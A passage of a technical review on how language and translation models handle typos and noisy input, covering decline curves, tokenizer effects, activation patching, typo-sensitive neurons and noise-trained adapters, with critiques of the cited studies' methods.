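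Korean typos give a weaker version of the same result. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, deleting spaces separated clean from noisy hidden states much less than errors inside syllables did, and it barely lowered accuracy in any of the four models. But the noise rate was a share of the spaces for deletions and a share of the syllables for the other errors. Text normally has fewer spaces than syllables, so there were fewer deletions than syllable errors.

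### A shared curve for missing words and separate curves for typos

Tao and colleagues asked whether increasing noise degrades different models at the same rate. They tested nine embedding models, which turn a sentence into a vector for uses such as search, and 18 decoder-only language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They either deleted words or altered characters, at rates $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 0.5.

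The main test for the embedding models used sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. A model's score $\rho$ is the rank correlation between those ratings and the cosine similarity of its vectors. Tao and colleagues described the loss of quality with this curve:

$$\frac{\rho(\varepsilon)}{\rho(0)} = A e^{-k\varepsilon} + (1 - A)$$

Here $k$ is the speed of the decline and $1 - A$ is the part of the score that noise never removes. For the embedding models, $A$ was close to 1, so the decline was close to a plain exponential. With $k = 1.5$ and 30% of the words missing, the formula predicts that a model keeps $e^{-0.45}$, or 64%, of its clean score. The nine models kept between 63% and 65%.

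The models' values of $k$ for missing words all lay between 1.41 and 1.57, which is surprisingly close for models that differ so much in design and size. For random characters, $k$ ranged from 5.68 to 8.70, and at a 10% rate the models kept between 51 and 63% of their scores. Tao and colleagues measure the spread with the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation across models divided by the mean), which was 2.2% for missing words, 14.2% for random characters and 11.4% for keyboard typos.

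The language models showed a milder version of the same split. Tao and colleagues measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the next-token probabilities for clean and noisy text, and fitted the curve to one minus that divergence. The coefficient of variation was 2.0% for missing words, 4.8% for random characters and 5.5% for keyboard typos. In these models, $A$ varied from 0.53 to 0.75, so their curves matched less closely than those of the embedding models. The outcome here is also a shift in output probabilities, and they did not check whether the language models' answers were right.

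A training experiment suggests that the shared curve comes from contrastive training, which adjusts a model to place the vectors of paired, related sentences close together and those of other sentences further apart. Tao and colleagues took eight encoders with different designs and original training, whose values of $k$ for missing words ranged from 2.1 to 9.7. After the same short contrastive training, all eight values fell between 1.41 and 1.57, the range of the nine embedding models. The encoders' coefficient of variation dropped from 14.3% to 2.8% for missing words, but only from 29.7% to 13.0% for random characters.

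Tao and colleagues attribute the remaining differences to retokenization. Among models that share a tokenizer, the coefficient of variation for random characters was lower (5.6% in one group and 8.6% in another). They also gave contrastive training to CANINE, an encoder that reads single characters instead of splitting words into tokens. With 10% random characters, it kept 70% of its score on clean text, compared with 49 to 55% for three encoders with ordinary tokenizers. All four did about equally well with missing words.

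### Token counts and clean scores as rival predictors

Token-edit distance is the number of tokens one has to insert, delete or replace to turn the clean sequence into the noisy one, divided by the clean length. It needs only the tokenizer, so it takes much less computation than representation distance. Turning "assembly" into "ass" and "sembly" takes two edits, while deleting the word takes one. At a 10% noise rate, Tao and colleagues found token-edit distances of 0.66 to 0.86 for random characters and 0.09 to 0.11 for missing words, which correctly ranks random characters as more harmful.

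Much of this six- to tenfold gap, which they attribute to retokenization, arises because character noise damages more words. If each character has a 10% chance of changing, about 41% of five-letter words contain an error, while deleting 10% of words affects only 10%. This roughly fourfold difference leaves a factor of about two for the extra tokens in each damaged word to explain. But heavier damage can't explain why the models' scores differ more under character noise. Deleting 30% of words lowers the embedding models' scores roughly as much as changing 10% of characters, but the scores spread over 2 points in the first case and 12 in the second.

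Token-edit distance ranks models as poorly as representation distance does. Among the tokenizers that Tao and colleagues compared, the one in the embedding model GTR-T5 had the largest token-edit distance for random characters (0.86), yet GTR-T5 declined most slowly of the nine models. Seven of the language models belong to the Qwen2.5 family and share a tokenizer, yet their output shifts at a 10% noise rate ranged from 0.266 to 0.363, most of the range across all 18 models (0.241 to 0.363).

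Representation distance contains information that a count of tokens lacks. At equal token-edit distance, removing a word moved the representation about three times as far as respelling one. That makes sense if the model can often recover a misspelled word but not a missing one. But representation distance may largely reflect the number of extra tokens. Li and colleagues found 23 words with several misspellings that added the same token a different number of times, such as "amazinggggg" and "amazinggggggg". For 17 of them, ranking the misspellings by the number of added tokens gave the same order as ranking them by similarity to the clean word.

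Clean accuracy is another easily measured predictor. Where models share a curve, a model's noisy score can be calculated from its clean one. For example, an embedding model with a clean score of 0.85 should score about 0.54 with 30% of the words missing, because models on that curve keep 64% of their clean score. Tao and colleagues also report forecasting a model's response from its clean accuracy with an average error of 3.5%.

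That figure comes from language models under character noise, and it overstates how useful the forecast is. Each model's forecast was the average curve of the other models. Every curve starts at the same point because the output shift is zero without noise, so a model's own accuracy adds nothing to its forecast. All models get nearly the same forecast, so it can't identify the most robust one, and the error is small because the models differ little. Tao and colleagues warn that the forecast gives no guarantee about the accuracy of the top answer.

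Models can rank quite differently by output shift and by how much accuracy they lose to noise. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had the fifth-largest output shift of the 18 models, but typos reduced its accuracy the least in the voice-assistant test by Ganesh and colleagues. The two studies used different noise and texts, so this is only a rough comparison. Yu and colleagues found a similar mismatch within a single study of French questions. Accuracy fell less for Qwen3-32B than for Qwen3-14B, but its loss on the right answers rose more, and two sizes of Gemma 3 showed the same pattern. The ranking of kinds of noise was more stable in that study. Keyboard typos reduced accuracy the most in all six models, by 0.89 to 4.02 points at the heavier setting. Someone who wants to know which errors to correct first could test one model and expect a similar answer for others.

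Models with different tokenizers usually differ in other ways too, which makes the tokenizer's effect hard to isolate. To isolate it, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026), in *TokSuite*, trained 14 models of about a billion parameters with the same design, starting values and mix of training data, but different tokenizers. They tested the models on easy questions such as "The capital of France is" and on versions that native speakers had altered in ways that real users might. They measured robustness as the drop in accuracy on the altered questions, as a share of accuracy on the originals.

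For English typos, scanning errors and similar noise, the drop in accuracy ranged from 10% with the TokenMonster tokenizer to 19% with Aya's. For English spelling and grammatical errors, it ranged from 4% with ByT5, which reads single bytes, to 18% with Tekken. TokenMonster had the smallest average drop across all kinds of alteration, 17%, although it has only 32,000 tokens and its makers built it from English text alone. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that splitting a word the same way every time helps. Many tokenizers have separate tokens for "hello" with and without a space in front. Vocabulary size and the average number of tokens per word did not explain which models were robust. The TokenMonster model was also less accurate on clean questions.

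The individual differences are less certain than the overall effect, because the general part of the benchmark starts from only 40 questions per language. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, training a small model on randomly varied token splits raised its TokSuite accuracy on keyboard errors from 29% to 41%. These figures match 12 and 17 correct answers out of 41, which would be a difference of only five answers.

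Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that the tokenizer matters more than size. Among the models they trained with the Llama 3.2 tokenizer, the average drop was 26% at 300 million parameters, 26% at 1 billion and 22% at 7 billion. But they note that noise, the category that includes typos, was the exception to this flat pattern, so a larger model may still help with ordinary misspellings.

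## Experiments that restore clean activations

A typo changes hidden states throughout the network, and many of those changes may be harmless. Correlating the size of the changes with failure cannot identify the harmful ones. Activation patching can help find them because it restores the clean activations at one place in the network at a time.

### Patching one misspelled question

Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, use a multiple-choice question about a man who warms his hands by rubbing them. The clean version asks "Which skin surface will produce the most heat?" and the right answer is "dry palms". The misspelled version asks "Wihch sikn surface wlil produce the most haet?" Suppose a model answers the clean version correctly but picks "wet palms" for the misspelled one. Patching layer 10 then takes four steps:

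1. Run the model on the clean question and save the hidden states at layer 10.
2. Run it on the misspelled question as far as layer 10.
3. Overwrite the hidden states there with the saved ones, for all tokens or only for some.
4. Let the remaining layers run and check whether the answer is now "dry palms".

Repeating this for every layer and many questions gives a recovery curve, the share of failures that a patch at each layer undoes.

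A successful patch shows that the restored states were sufficient to bring back the answer, but not that they were necessary (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). Testing necessity requires the reverse experiment, which inserts noisy states into the clean run to see whether the answer breaks. The two experiments can give different results. For example, if a model has to read both "skin" and "heat" correctly, restoring only one of them in the noisy run recovers nothing, although corrupting either one in the clean run is enough to cause the failure.

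Labiosa and colleagues used two controls. The first, patching every layer at once, gives a ceiling on recovery. If this often fails to restore the right answer, the procedure is unreliable, so they trusted a model's results only when the ceiling was at least 80%. The second, inserting random vectors, gives a floor, because a model that is nearly tied between answers may change its answer after any disturbance. In Qwen2.5-14B, random vectors undid 20.5% of failures, so the 26.2% recovery at that model's worst layer means very little.

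Patching also requires the two versions to have the same number of tokens. If "heat" is one token but "haet" becomes "ha" and "et", a position-by-position patch puts the clean state for the question mark onto "et". Garg and Beck therefore excluded pairs with different token counts, and Chan and colleagues patched only text with replaced or shuffled tokens. These restrictions probably exclude many ordinary misspellings, since typos often add tokens. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that changing the type of corruption or the measure of recovery can also change the conclusions, and that some corruptions may make models behave abnormally.

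### Where noise moves the hidden states and where restoring them helps

For each model, Labiosa and colleagues compared the sentence-level representation distance at each layer with the recovery from patching that layer alone. The table gives the rank correlation between these two measures and the ceiling for each model.

| Model | Ceiling | Correlation, distance and recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 100% | −0.88 |
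| Llama-3-8B | 90% | −0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% | 0.03 |
| Mistral-7B | at most 65% | −0.75 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60% | 0.39 |

Only Phi and Llama passed the 80% test, and in both, patching tended to help least at the layers where the distance was largest. This result compares layers within a model, so it doesn't show whether the model is robust or which of its inputs will fail.

The result comes from 50 pairs of problems for Phi and 100 for Llama. Excluding the other three models is reasonable because their low ceilings suggest a fault in the patching. If a patch replaced every hidden state of the question at every layer, the model would in effect be reading the clean question and should nearly always answer it correctly. A ceiling of 60% suggests the patch missed some states or put some in the wrong place. Labiosa and colleagues do not specify which tokens they patched or how they handled typos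 that add tokens.

They report p-values below 0.001 for both correlations, which is hard to reconcile with their own estimate of three to five independent observations. Three unrelated points fall into exactly reversed order one time in six, and five points one time in 120, so even a perfect correlation would not give a p-value below 0.001. They calculated the p-values by resampling blocks of neighbouring layers, which allows for the similarity between neighbours but doesn't remove a trend that runs through the whole network.

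Such trends could produce Llama's correlation by themselves. Its distance grows with depth, while its recovery peaks at layer 1 and stays above the baseline only through layer 8. A rising curve and a falling curve have a strong negative correlation even if nothing connects them. For instance, *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) reports that the output of the feed-forward blocks (the part of each layer that processes one token at a time) grew towards the last layers in all 11 models. If Llama behaves the same way, that growth would also correlate negatively with recovery, although it has nothing to do with noise.

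Recovery can fall with the depth of the patch for reasons unrelated to where the damage is. A model writes its solution to a mathematics problem one token at a time, and each new token draws on the question's hidden states at every layer. Patching at layer 20 makes those states clean from that layer upwards, but new tokens still attend to the noisy states in the layers below. Patching at layer 1 leaves almost no noisy states for them to attend to.

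The choice of tokens could have the same effect. Garg and Beck patched altered and unaltered words separately in five models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Restoring the altered words changed the score of the right answer most in early layers, while restoring the other tokens mattered more in later layers, because the effect of the typo had by then spread to the rest of the sentence. Both ends of this pattern follow from the network's architecture, since unaltered words have identical vectors in both runs before the first layer, and only the final token determines the next prediction after the last layer. The experiment adds the depth of the crossover, which varied by task.

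Phi's correlation of −0.88 has a different problem, which is that it should be positive if distance and recovery both fall with depth. Phi's distance shrinks by the middle of the network (the "spike-and-suppress" pattern) and is flat or falling overall. Its recovery is highest at layers 1 to 8 and drops to the baseline at layer 18.

The numbers could still be consistent if the distance fell sharply after the input and then rose slowly. Suppose it starts at 1, drops to 0.42 at layer 1 and rises steadily to 0.5 at layer 32. A straight line fitted to these values slopes slightly downwards, but their rank correlation with layer is positive because they rise at every layer after the first. Labiosa and colleagues describe the curve differently, though, so Phi's coefficient deserves little weight until someone explains the discrepancy.

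The Llama results still support a weaker conclusion, that the layer with the largest distance is a poor predictor of where restoring clean states will help. A large distance in a late layer may simply result from a small one in an early layer. Showing that distance and recovery are opposed in any stronger sense would require removing the trend with depth, for example by correlating their changes from one layer to the next. Using questions with one-token answers would also help, because later tokens could not then use activations from the unpatched layers.

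### Failures that one layer does not undo

Han and colleagues patched 60 flipped problems in each of three models, one layer at a time, at the tokens that differed from the original problem. The rewordings changed names and number formats and did not add typos. Patching undid 43 of the 60 failures in Llama-3-8B, 3 in Mistral-7B and none in Qwen2.5-7B. They conclude that failures pass through a narrow part of Llama but spread along many routes in the other two models. If so, a measurement at one layer and the changed tokens could capture much of what goes wrong in Llama but would miss most of it in Mistral and Qwen. A measurement that covered more tokens or layers might still work.

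However, they report neither a ceiling nor a floor. Changing "$5" to "5 dollars" can reorder the tokens or add new ones, and a misaligned patch could recover nothing, regardless of what caused the failure. In Labiosa and colleagues' tests, the Qwen and Mistral models of the same size also responded poorly to patching, even with every layer restored. Part of the contrast may therefore come from how well the procedure works in each model, although a ceiling of about two thirds is still far above zero.

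They also switched off the attention part or the feed-forward part of one layer at a time by setting its output to zero. Switching off attention at some layer corrected 24 of Qwen's 60 failures, and switching off a feed-forward block corrected 29. Oddly, restoring clean hidden states had corrected none. Without a random control, the corrections from switching parts off may be luck. Qwen has 28 layers, so a problem where the right and wrong answers are nearly tied gets 28 chances to change back, and on average only about two layers per problem produced a correction.

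Han and colleagues also calculated the mean difference between hidden states for original and reworded problems and added it to the reworded runs. This recovered 12.2% of Llama's failures, compared with 72% when they inserted each problem's own clean states. The two figures come from different sets of problems, but they suggest that the harmful part of the shift varies from problem to problem.

Garg and Beck came closer to the reverse experiment. They added a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the shift caused by noise at the last token of a clean run, then compared the actual change in the answer's score with the change predicted from the score's slope at the clean state. The prediction was accurate for a quarter of the shift. For the whole shift at the final layer, the error was about six to eight times as large on inputs where the model failed as on inputs where it still succeeded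 despite the noise. Liu and Chu's bound uses the same slope, so it may be least accurate for the inputs it is meant to flag.

Garg and Beck attribute the larger errors to greater curvature, meaning that the slope changes faster along the shift. But larger errors are partly expected, because failing inputs are the ones where the answer's score changed a lot. A longer shift would also increase the error. Garg and Beck argue against this explanation because the gap between the groups widened as they inserted more of the shift, but longer shifts can produce that pattern too.

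In the same models, the cosine distance at the last token was often similar for misspelled questions they answered correctly and those they got wrong. But a probe could tell clean questions from altered ones almost perfectly.

### Attention heads that copy tokens

Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, and the smallest GPT-2 has 144 of them. Chan and colleagues replaced or shuffled 30% of the tokens in a text, then restored the clean output of one head at a time. They measured recovery, the share of the added loss that restoring each head removed. If noise raised the loss from 4 to 8 and restoring a head lowered it to 7.8, the recovery would be 5%.

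They also gave each head a copying score by passing 5,000 random vocabulary tokens through its weights and counting how often the five tokens the head promoted most included the input token. Heads with higher copying scores tended to give more recovery, with a rank correlation of 0.74 for replaced tokens and 0.60 for shuffled ones. When they used one average per head and controlled for the head's layer and the overall size of its weights, the correlations were 0.73 and 0.51, so a trend with depth does not explain this result, although it might explain Llama's.

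The table compares copying heads with induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen before. The first two columns show how strongly each score correlated with the change in a head's attention spread under noise.

| Type of head | Attention, replaced | Attention, shuffled | Recovery, replaced | Recovery, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 0.57 | 0.61 | −0.15 | −0.02 |
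| Copying | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Under noise, heads with high induction scores tended to spread their attention more widely, but restoring their clean activations was not especially helpful. The change in a head's attention was therefore a poor predictor of how much restoring that head would help.

Copying heads may help because their clean output carries information about the original tokens, so the patch may supply text that the noise had removed. Chan and colleagues do not claim that copying itself causes the recovery, and they note that these heads may just have more influence in general.

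### Switching off the neurons that respond to typos

*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* identified the components that responded most strongly to typos and switched them off, instead of restoring clean activations. The models had to name a word from its dictionary definition, such as "cygnet" from "a young swan". The researchers kept only definitions that the model could already solve, then inserted a random letter or digit into an important word, for example turning "young" into "youneg".

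A neuron here is one number inside a feed-forward block. It might respond to the extra token instead of the typo, so the researchers added a control. If "youneg" became "you" and "neg", they also fed the model the correctly spelled word in two pieces, such as "y" and "oung". Each neuron's score was

$$\Delta_n = s_n^{\text{typo}} - \max\left(s_n^{\text{clean}},\, s_n^{\text{split}}\right)$$

where $s_n$ is the neuron's average activation on each version. They called the 0.5% of neurons with the highest scores typo neurons.

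Many of these neurons were in the first fifth of the layers in Gemma 2 and in the last fifth in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, though all three families also had many in between. The researchers interpret these locations using a hypothesis from Lad and colleagues that early layers join tokens into words, middle layers build up features from context and turn them into predictions, and the last layers remove noise from the prediction. Lad and colleagues based it partly on experiments in which deleting or swapping layers was catastrophic at the first layer but did little harm in the middle. They describe the boundaries between stages as fuzzy, so a neuron's layer is only a hint about its function.

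The researchers then set the typo neurons to zero and, separately, an equal number of random neurons. The table shows how many more points of accuracy the models lost without the typo neurons than without the random ones.

| Model | Extra loss, clean text | Extra loss, one typo |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 14 | 14 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | 6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 18 | 15 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10 | 10 |
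| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 6 | 11 |

Removing the neurons made every model worse on both noisy and clean input. If the neurons mainly repaired typos, the values in the second column should be clearly larger than those in the first. This is true of only three Qwen models, by 5 points each. In those models, some of the internal response to typos seems to be part of the repair. In the other seven, the neurons matter for the task in general, and removing them did not make the models noticeably less robust. The researchers also conclude that typo neurons help process ordinary grammar and word structure. They ran each experiment only once, so small differences in the table mean little.

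They also compared Gemma 2's responses to 100 definitions that it still solved with a typo and 100 that it no longer solved. In all three model sizes, more typo neurons were active between about 20% and 40% of the way through the network when the model succeeded. When the 9B and 27B models failed, more were active in the early layers. A strong response could therefore accompany either success or failure, depending on the depth, and a single measure of distance would mix the two. The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish neurons that repair typos from neurons that typos have disrupted.

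The results for attention heads are less clear. The heads that responded most to typos mostly spread their attention more widely. Switching off 1.5% of heads did so much general damage that typo heads often couldn't be usefully compared with random ones. In Gemma 2 27B, accuracy on misspelled definitions fell from 95% to 67% without the typo heads and to 33% without random heads. In Qwen2.5 3B, it was 41% without the typo heads and 88% without random heads.

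Heimersheim and Nanda warn that switching off a component can also understate its importance, because other components may partly compensate for its loss. Garg and Beck took a small model trained on number sequences and disabled all eight heads in one layer at a time. With 30% of the numbers corrupted, the model's average accuracy fell only from 67% to 65%.

*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* provides more direct evidence of repair. Models read correctly spelled words one character at a time, and researchers blocked attention between characters of the same word. Blocking it in the early layers made the whole word harder to recover from the hidden states and substantially lowered task accuracy, while blocking it only in later layers did much less harm. The early changes in the hidden states were therefore part of how the model rebuilt the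 word. The experiment did not test whether the same process can correct a wrong letter.

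## Experiments that train models to change their internal sensitivity

Unlike activation patching, which changes only a single run, training changes the model itself, so researchers can compare versions of one network that cope with errors to different degrees. Some experiments make a model more robust and then check whether its representation distance and error detectability have changed. Others train a model to bring its hidden states for clean and noisy input closer together, and then check whether it has become more robust. Only the second kind can show that a smaller distance causes robustness, because it changes the distance directly.

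### Translation models trained on errors

In *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2025) trained four translation models, OPUS-MT, mBART, M2M100 and NLLB, to cope with grammatical errors and then examined their hidden states. OPUS-MT models each translate one language into another, while the other three each cover between 50 and more than 200 languages. All of them have an encoder, which turns the source sentence into hidden states, and a decoder, which uses those states to write the translation.

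The sentences came from debates in the European Parliament, translated from English into four languages and from French into Spanish. A program added one error to each sentence where it could: a wrong article, a wrong preposition, or a noun switched between singular and plural. For each error type, Issam and colleagues trained one copy of every model on the noisy sentences paired with correct translations, and another copy on the same sentences without the errors. The clean-trained copy serves as a control, because training on parliamentary debates improves their translation whether or not the text has errors.

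They scored translations with COMET, a neural network that compares a translation with a reference translation and whose scores match human judgments fairly well. The table shows how many COMET points each version lost to article errors when translating from English into Spanish.

| Model | Original | Trained on clean text | Trained on noisy text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
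| M2M100 | 1.15 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| mBART | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.04 |
| NLLB | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.01 |

The original NLLB scored 78.34 on clean sentences and 77.60 on noisy ones. The noise-trained copy scored 78.81 and 78.80, so becoming robust did not lower its score on clean sentences. The clean-trained copy scored 78.82 on clean sentences but 0.68 points lower on noisy ones, so extra training alone did not make NLLB robust.

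Prepositions were harder, with NLLB's loss falling only from 0.83 to 0.29 points. They caused the largest remaining loss in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and language pair. This is probably because a wrong preposition can remove information that the rest of the sentence doesn't supply, such as whether a letter was "to" or "from" the committee. A reader can usually guess a missing "the" from context.

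The result also held for sentences with several errors. A program called Morpheus searched for the wrong word endings that did the most damage. These errors lowered the original models' scores by 2.6 to 5.1 points and the noise-trained copies' scores by 0.1 to 0.8. But each copy was tested on the type of error it had trained on, so the experiment does not show how well the models would handle unfamiliar errors.

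### Detecting an error and then correcting it

Issam and colleagues measured word-level representation distance as one minus the CKA between the hidden states of the wrong words and those of the right words in the same places. In the original models, this distance generally shrank from one encoder layer to the next, although for prepositions it grew again in the deeper layers. Some of the shrinking would happen even if the model corrected nothing, because "a" and "the" take in the same context when they fill the same place in a sentence. The clean-trained copies followed much the same pattern, but in the noise-trained copies the distance fell almost to zero in most cases.

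They also trained linear probes to detect the wrong word at each layer. In all versions, errors became easier to detect through roughly the first half of the encoder. Detectability then mostly levelled off in the original and clean-trained models but fell in the noise-trained ones.

These two results are more convincing together than separately. CKA does not detect a shift that all the wrong words share. A linear probe would easily detect one, but the probes became worse at detecting errors in the deeper layers.

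Issam and colleagues conclude that the encoder detects the error in its lower layers and then corrects it by moving the wrong word's representation towards that of the correct word. The noise-trained copies generally did not beat the original models' best detection scores, even though they had trained on the errors, so their advantage seems to come from better correction.

This result complicates using the detectability of errors to predict robustness. When Yin and colleagues compared ELMo, BERT and RoBERTa, errors in the input were easiest to detect in the most robust encoder. Here, they are harder to detect in the deeper layers of the more robust version, apparently because it has corrected them.

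Probes detected noun-number errors much better in French (a maximum F1 of 0.84) than in English (0.48), probably because French articles and adjectives also mark number. The same errors lowered the original models' translation scores by 0.31 to 0.60 points from French into Spanish and by 0.66 to 0.97 points from English into Spanish. The cues that reveal an error may also help the model repair it, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only two source languages, and their training sentences differed.

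The design of the experiment probably made a small distance between noisy and clean hidden states more likely. Issam and colleagues trained only the encoder and froze the decoder, so the encoder could improve noisy translations only by producing states that the decoder could already translate well. States close to the clean ones are an obvious solution. In a separate comparison, training only the encoder gave almost as much robustness as training the whole model, while training only the decoder did not. Correcting the source representation seems to be the easier way to make these models robust, but the distance might not fall so close to zero if the whole model were trained.

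### The "robustness heads"

To find out what moves the wrong word's representation, Issam and colleagues switched off one attention head at a time and measured the distance between the representations of the wrong word and the right one. They use the name "robustness heads" for the heads whose removal increased this distance the most. For article errors in English, these heads attended mainly to adjectives and nouns, which help determine whether "a" or "an" is correct. For noun-number errors, they attended mainly to adjectives and determiners, and for preposition errors, mainly to verbs, nouns and determiners.

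Training changed this attention only slightly. In M2M100, the average attention to adjectives for French noun-number errors rose from 0.030 to 0.035, and in some other cases attention did not clearly change.

The bigger difference was in how much the heads affected the wrong word's representation. Issam and colleagues also identified "influential heads", whose removal changed that representation most. In the noise-trained copies, these heads were more often also robustness heads, especially in deeper layers. The researchers take this as a sign that the trained models rely more on robustness heads.

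But some of this overlap follows from the definitions. Let $\tilde{w}$ be the set of hidden states for the wrong words, $w$ the set for the right words, and $\tilde{w}_h$ the wrong words' states after switching off head $h$. The two scores are

$$\text{influence} = 1 - \mathrm{CKA}(\tilde{w}_h, \tilde{w}), \qquad \text{robustness} = 1 - \mathrm{CKA}(\tilde{w}_h, w)$$

If training makes $\tilde{w}$ and $w$ nearly identical, the two scores also become nearly identical and pick the same heads. The greater overlap may therefore only reflect the smaller distance. A stronger test would switch off the robustness heads and check whether translation quality falls more for noisy sentences than for clean ones. Issam and colleagues do not report such a test.

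### Learning to restore the clean sentence

An earlier translation study found a similar link between distance and performance. Li, Rei and Specia (2021), in *Visual Cues and Error Correction for Translation Robustness*, translated image captions with errors that people might make, such as "a pink flour is starting to bloom". They added a second decoder that had to reconstruct the clean English caption from the same encoder states that the translation decoder used. The total loss was

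$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda L_{\text{correction}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the correction task counts. Nothing in this loss mentions distance, but it rewards an encoder that keeps the intended words recoverable. Some of their models also received the image that the caption described.

The table compares four models trained on captions with up to four altered words. Distance is the average cosine distance between each word's clean and noisy states in the last encoder layer. METEOR measures how well the French translations of noisy captions match reference translations.

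| Model | Distance | METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.065 | 55.2 |
| With image | 0.060 | 56.8 |
| With correction task | 0.054 | 57.4 |
| With both | 0.048 | 59.0 |

The models with smaller distances translated noisy captions better, and the four models rank in the same order by German score as by distance. Two unrelated rankings of four models would match one time in 24. These models share a design and a word-level vocabulary, so anisotropy and retokenization distort the comparison much less than they would between, say, Phi-3.5 and Llama-3-8B. Distance may therefore be a better guide to robustness among versions of one model than among unrelated models.

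It still does not show that the smaller distance improved the translations. For instance, the translation decoder received the image directly. If a typo turned "orange" into "strange", the decoder could get the colour of the ball from the picture, however the encoder had represented the word.

### A loss term that may not have reduced the distance

Other experiments change the distance first and then measure task performance. Tao and colleagues, for example, used contrastive training on embedding models. But those models' task scores are calculated from the similarity of their vectors, so moving the vectors changes the scores almost by definition. Language models that have to produce an answer are a harder test.

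Labiosa and colleagues trained LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to a network whose original weights stay fixed. The adapters learned from GSM8K mathematics problems with noise in the questions and clean solutions as targets. In some runs, the researchers added a "stability loss":

$$L_{\text{stab}} = 1 - \cos(\bar{h}^{\text{adapted}}, \bar{h}^{\text{frozen}})$$

Here $\bar{h}^{\text{adapted}}$ is the average hidden state of the model with adapters, and $\bar{h}^{\text{frozen}}$ is the original model's. In an early test, adapters trained with this term in layers 15 to 19 of Phi-3.5 appeared to raise accuracy on noisy problems by 7.3 points.

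The gain came from a fault in the test, which stopped each answer after 100 tokens. This often cut off a solution before its final line, and the test then scored the answer as empty. Adapters that made solutions shorter therefore looked better even if the solutions were less accurate. With a limit of 512 tokens, the same adapters lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. The fault also affected adapters trained without the stability loss. In Qwen2.5-7B, their apparent gain of 11.6 points became a drop of 7.5 points with the longer limit.

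Phi-3.5 also dropped 3.5 points with freshly trained adapters in the same layers and no stability loss, so that figure is weak evidence of the stability loss's own effect. In a more informative comparison that held everything else fixed, adding the stability loss lowered accuracy on noisy problems by a further 1.2 to 3.9 points, depending on the random seed.

Labiosa and colleagues do not specify whether the adapted and frozen versions of the model read the noisy or the clean question, so it is unclear whether this counts against reducing representation distance. If the adapted model read the noisy question and the frozen model the clean one, the term would pull noisy states towards clean ones. If both read the noisy question, the term would hold the noisy states where they were before training and so penalize any correction of the error. If both read the clean question, it would only protect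 the model's normal processing.

They also don't report whether the distance between clean and noisy states fell after training. This particular penalty did not help, but that is not good evidence that a smaller distance fails to improve robustness.

### Adapters at different depths

Labiosa and colleagues also trained adapters without the stability loss in one group of layers at a time. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over six kinds of noise in every row but the last.

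| Layers with adapters | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | −1.4 | −0.6 | −2.5 |
| 5–9 | −0.9 | −4.0 | −6.4 |
| 10–14 (Qwen 8–11) | −5.3 | −7.8 | not trained |
| 15–19 | −3.5 | −3.4 | −2.7 |
| 20–24 (Qwen 20–23) | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| 27–31 (Qwen 24–27) | +0.2 | +0.3 | +1.1 |
| All layers | −8.6 | −13.6 | −9.9 |
| All layers, clean problems | −8.1 | −14.1 | −11.4 |

Only adapters near the end of the network did no harm, and even those barely helped. Labiosa and colleagues attribute this to "cascade disruption", in which an adapter in an early layer changes what every later layer receives, even on clean input. They measured how far the adapters moved the hidden states for clean problems, and adapters in the earliest layers caused the largest total change.

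That explanation does not fit the whole table, because adapters in layers 0 to 4 caused the most disruption but did much less harm than those in the middle layers. The results also weaken the claim that patching identifies the worst places for adapters. In Phi-3.5, patching worked best at layers 1 to 8, where adapters lowered the score by about a point, but adapters in layers 10 to 14 caused the largest drop.

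The last two rows suggest instead that the training made the models worse at mathematics in general. Adapters in every layer lowered accuracy on clean and noisy problems by similar amounts, so robustness changed by at most 1.5 points. The learning rate may be part of the cause. Mistral-7B lost up to 19 points with adapters in the middle layers, but gained 0.13 points with one set retrained at a fifth of the original rate. Labiosa and colleagues excluded Mistral for this reason but report no similar check on the other models. They also don't report results for adapters trained on the same problems without noise. Issam and colleagues included this control, which makes their translation results easy to interpret.

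Most adapters changed accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions by less than half a point. This is consistent with damage that builds up over a long written solution.

Representation distance did not predict where adapters would work. Across layers, its rank correlation with the benefit of an adapter was −0.55 in Phi-3.5 but 0.63 in Llama-3-8B, and neither correlation was statistically significant.

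### Aligning hidden states or cleaning up the text

In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) tested alignment more directly. They altered the instruction given to the model, such as "classify this statement as positive or negative", but not the examples to be classified. A search program chose the character edits or word replacements that did the most damage. The word replacements could be too severe for a reader to recover the meaning easily, as when "pair of sentences" became "coupling of condemns".

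Agrawal and colleagues used Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large. To align the hidden states, they ran the original model on a clean text and the model with adapters on its altered version, and trained the adapters to reduce the cosine distance between the two average hidden states. They took these averages at layer 16 of 32 in Llama and at the end of the encoder in Flan-T5. The original model stays fixed during training, so the loss moves the hidden state of the altered text towards that of the clean text.

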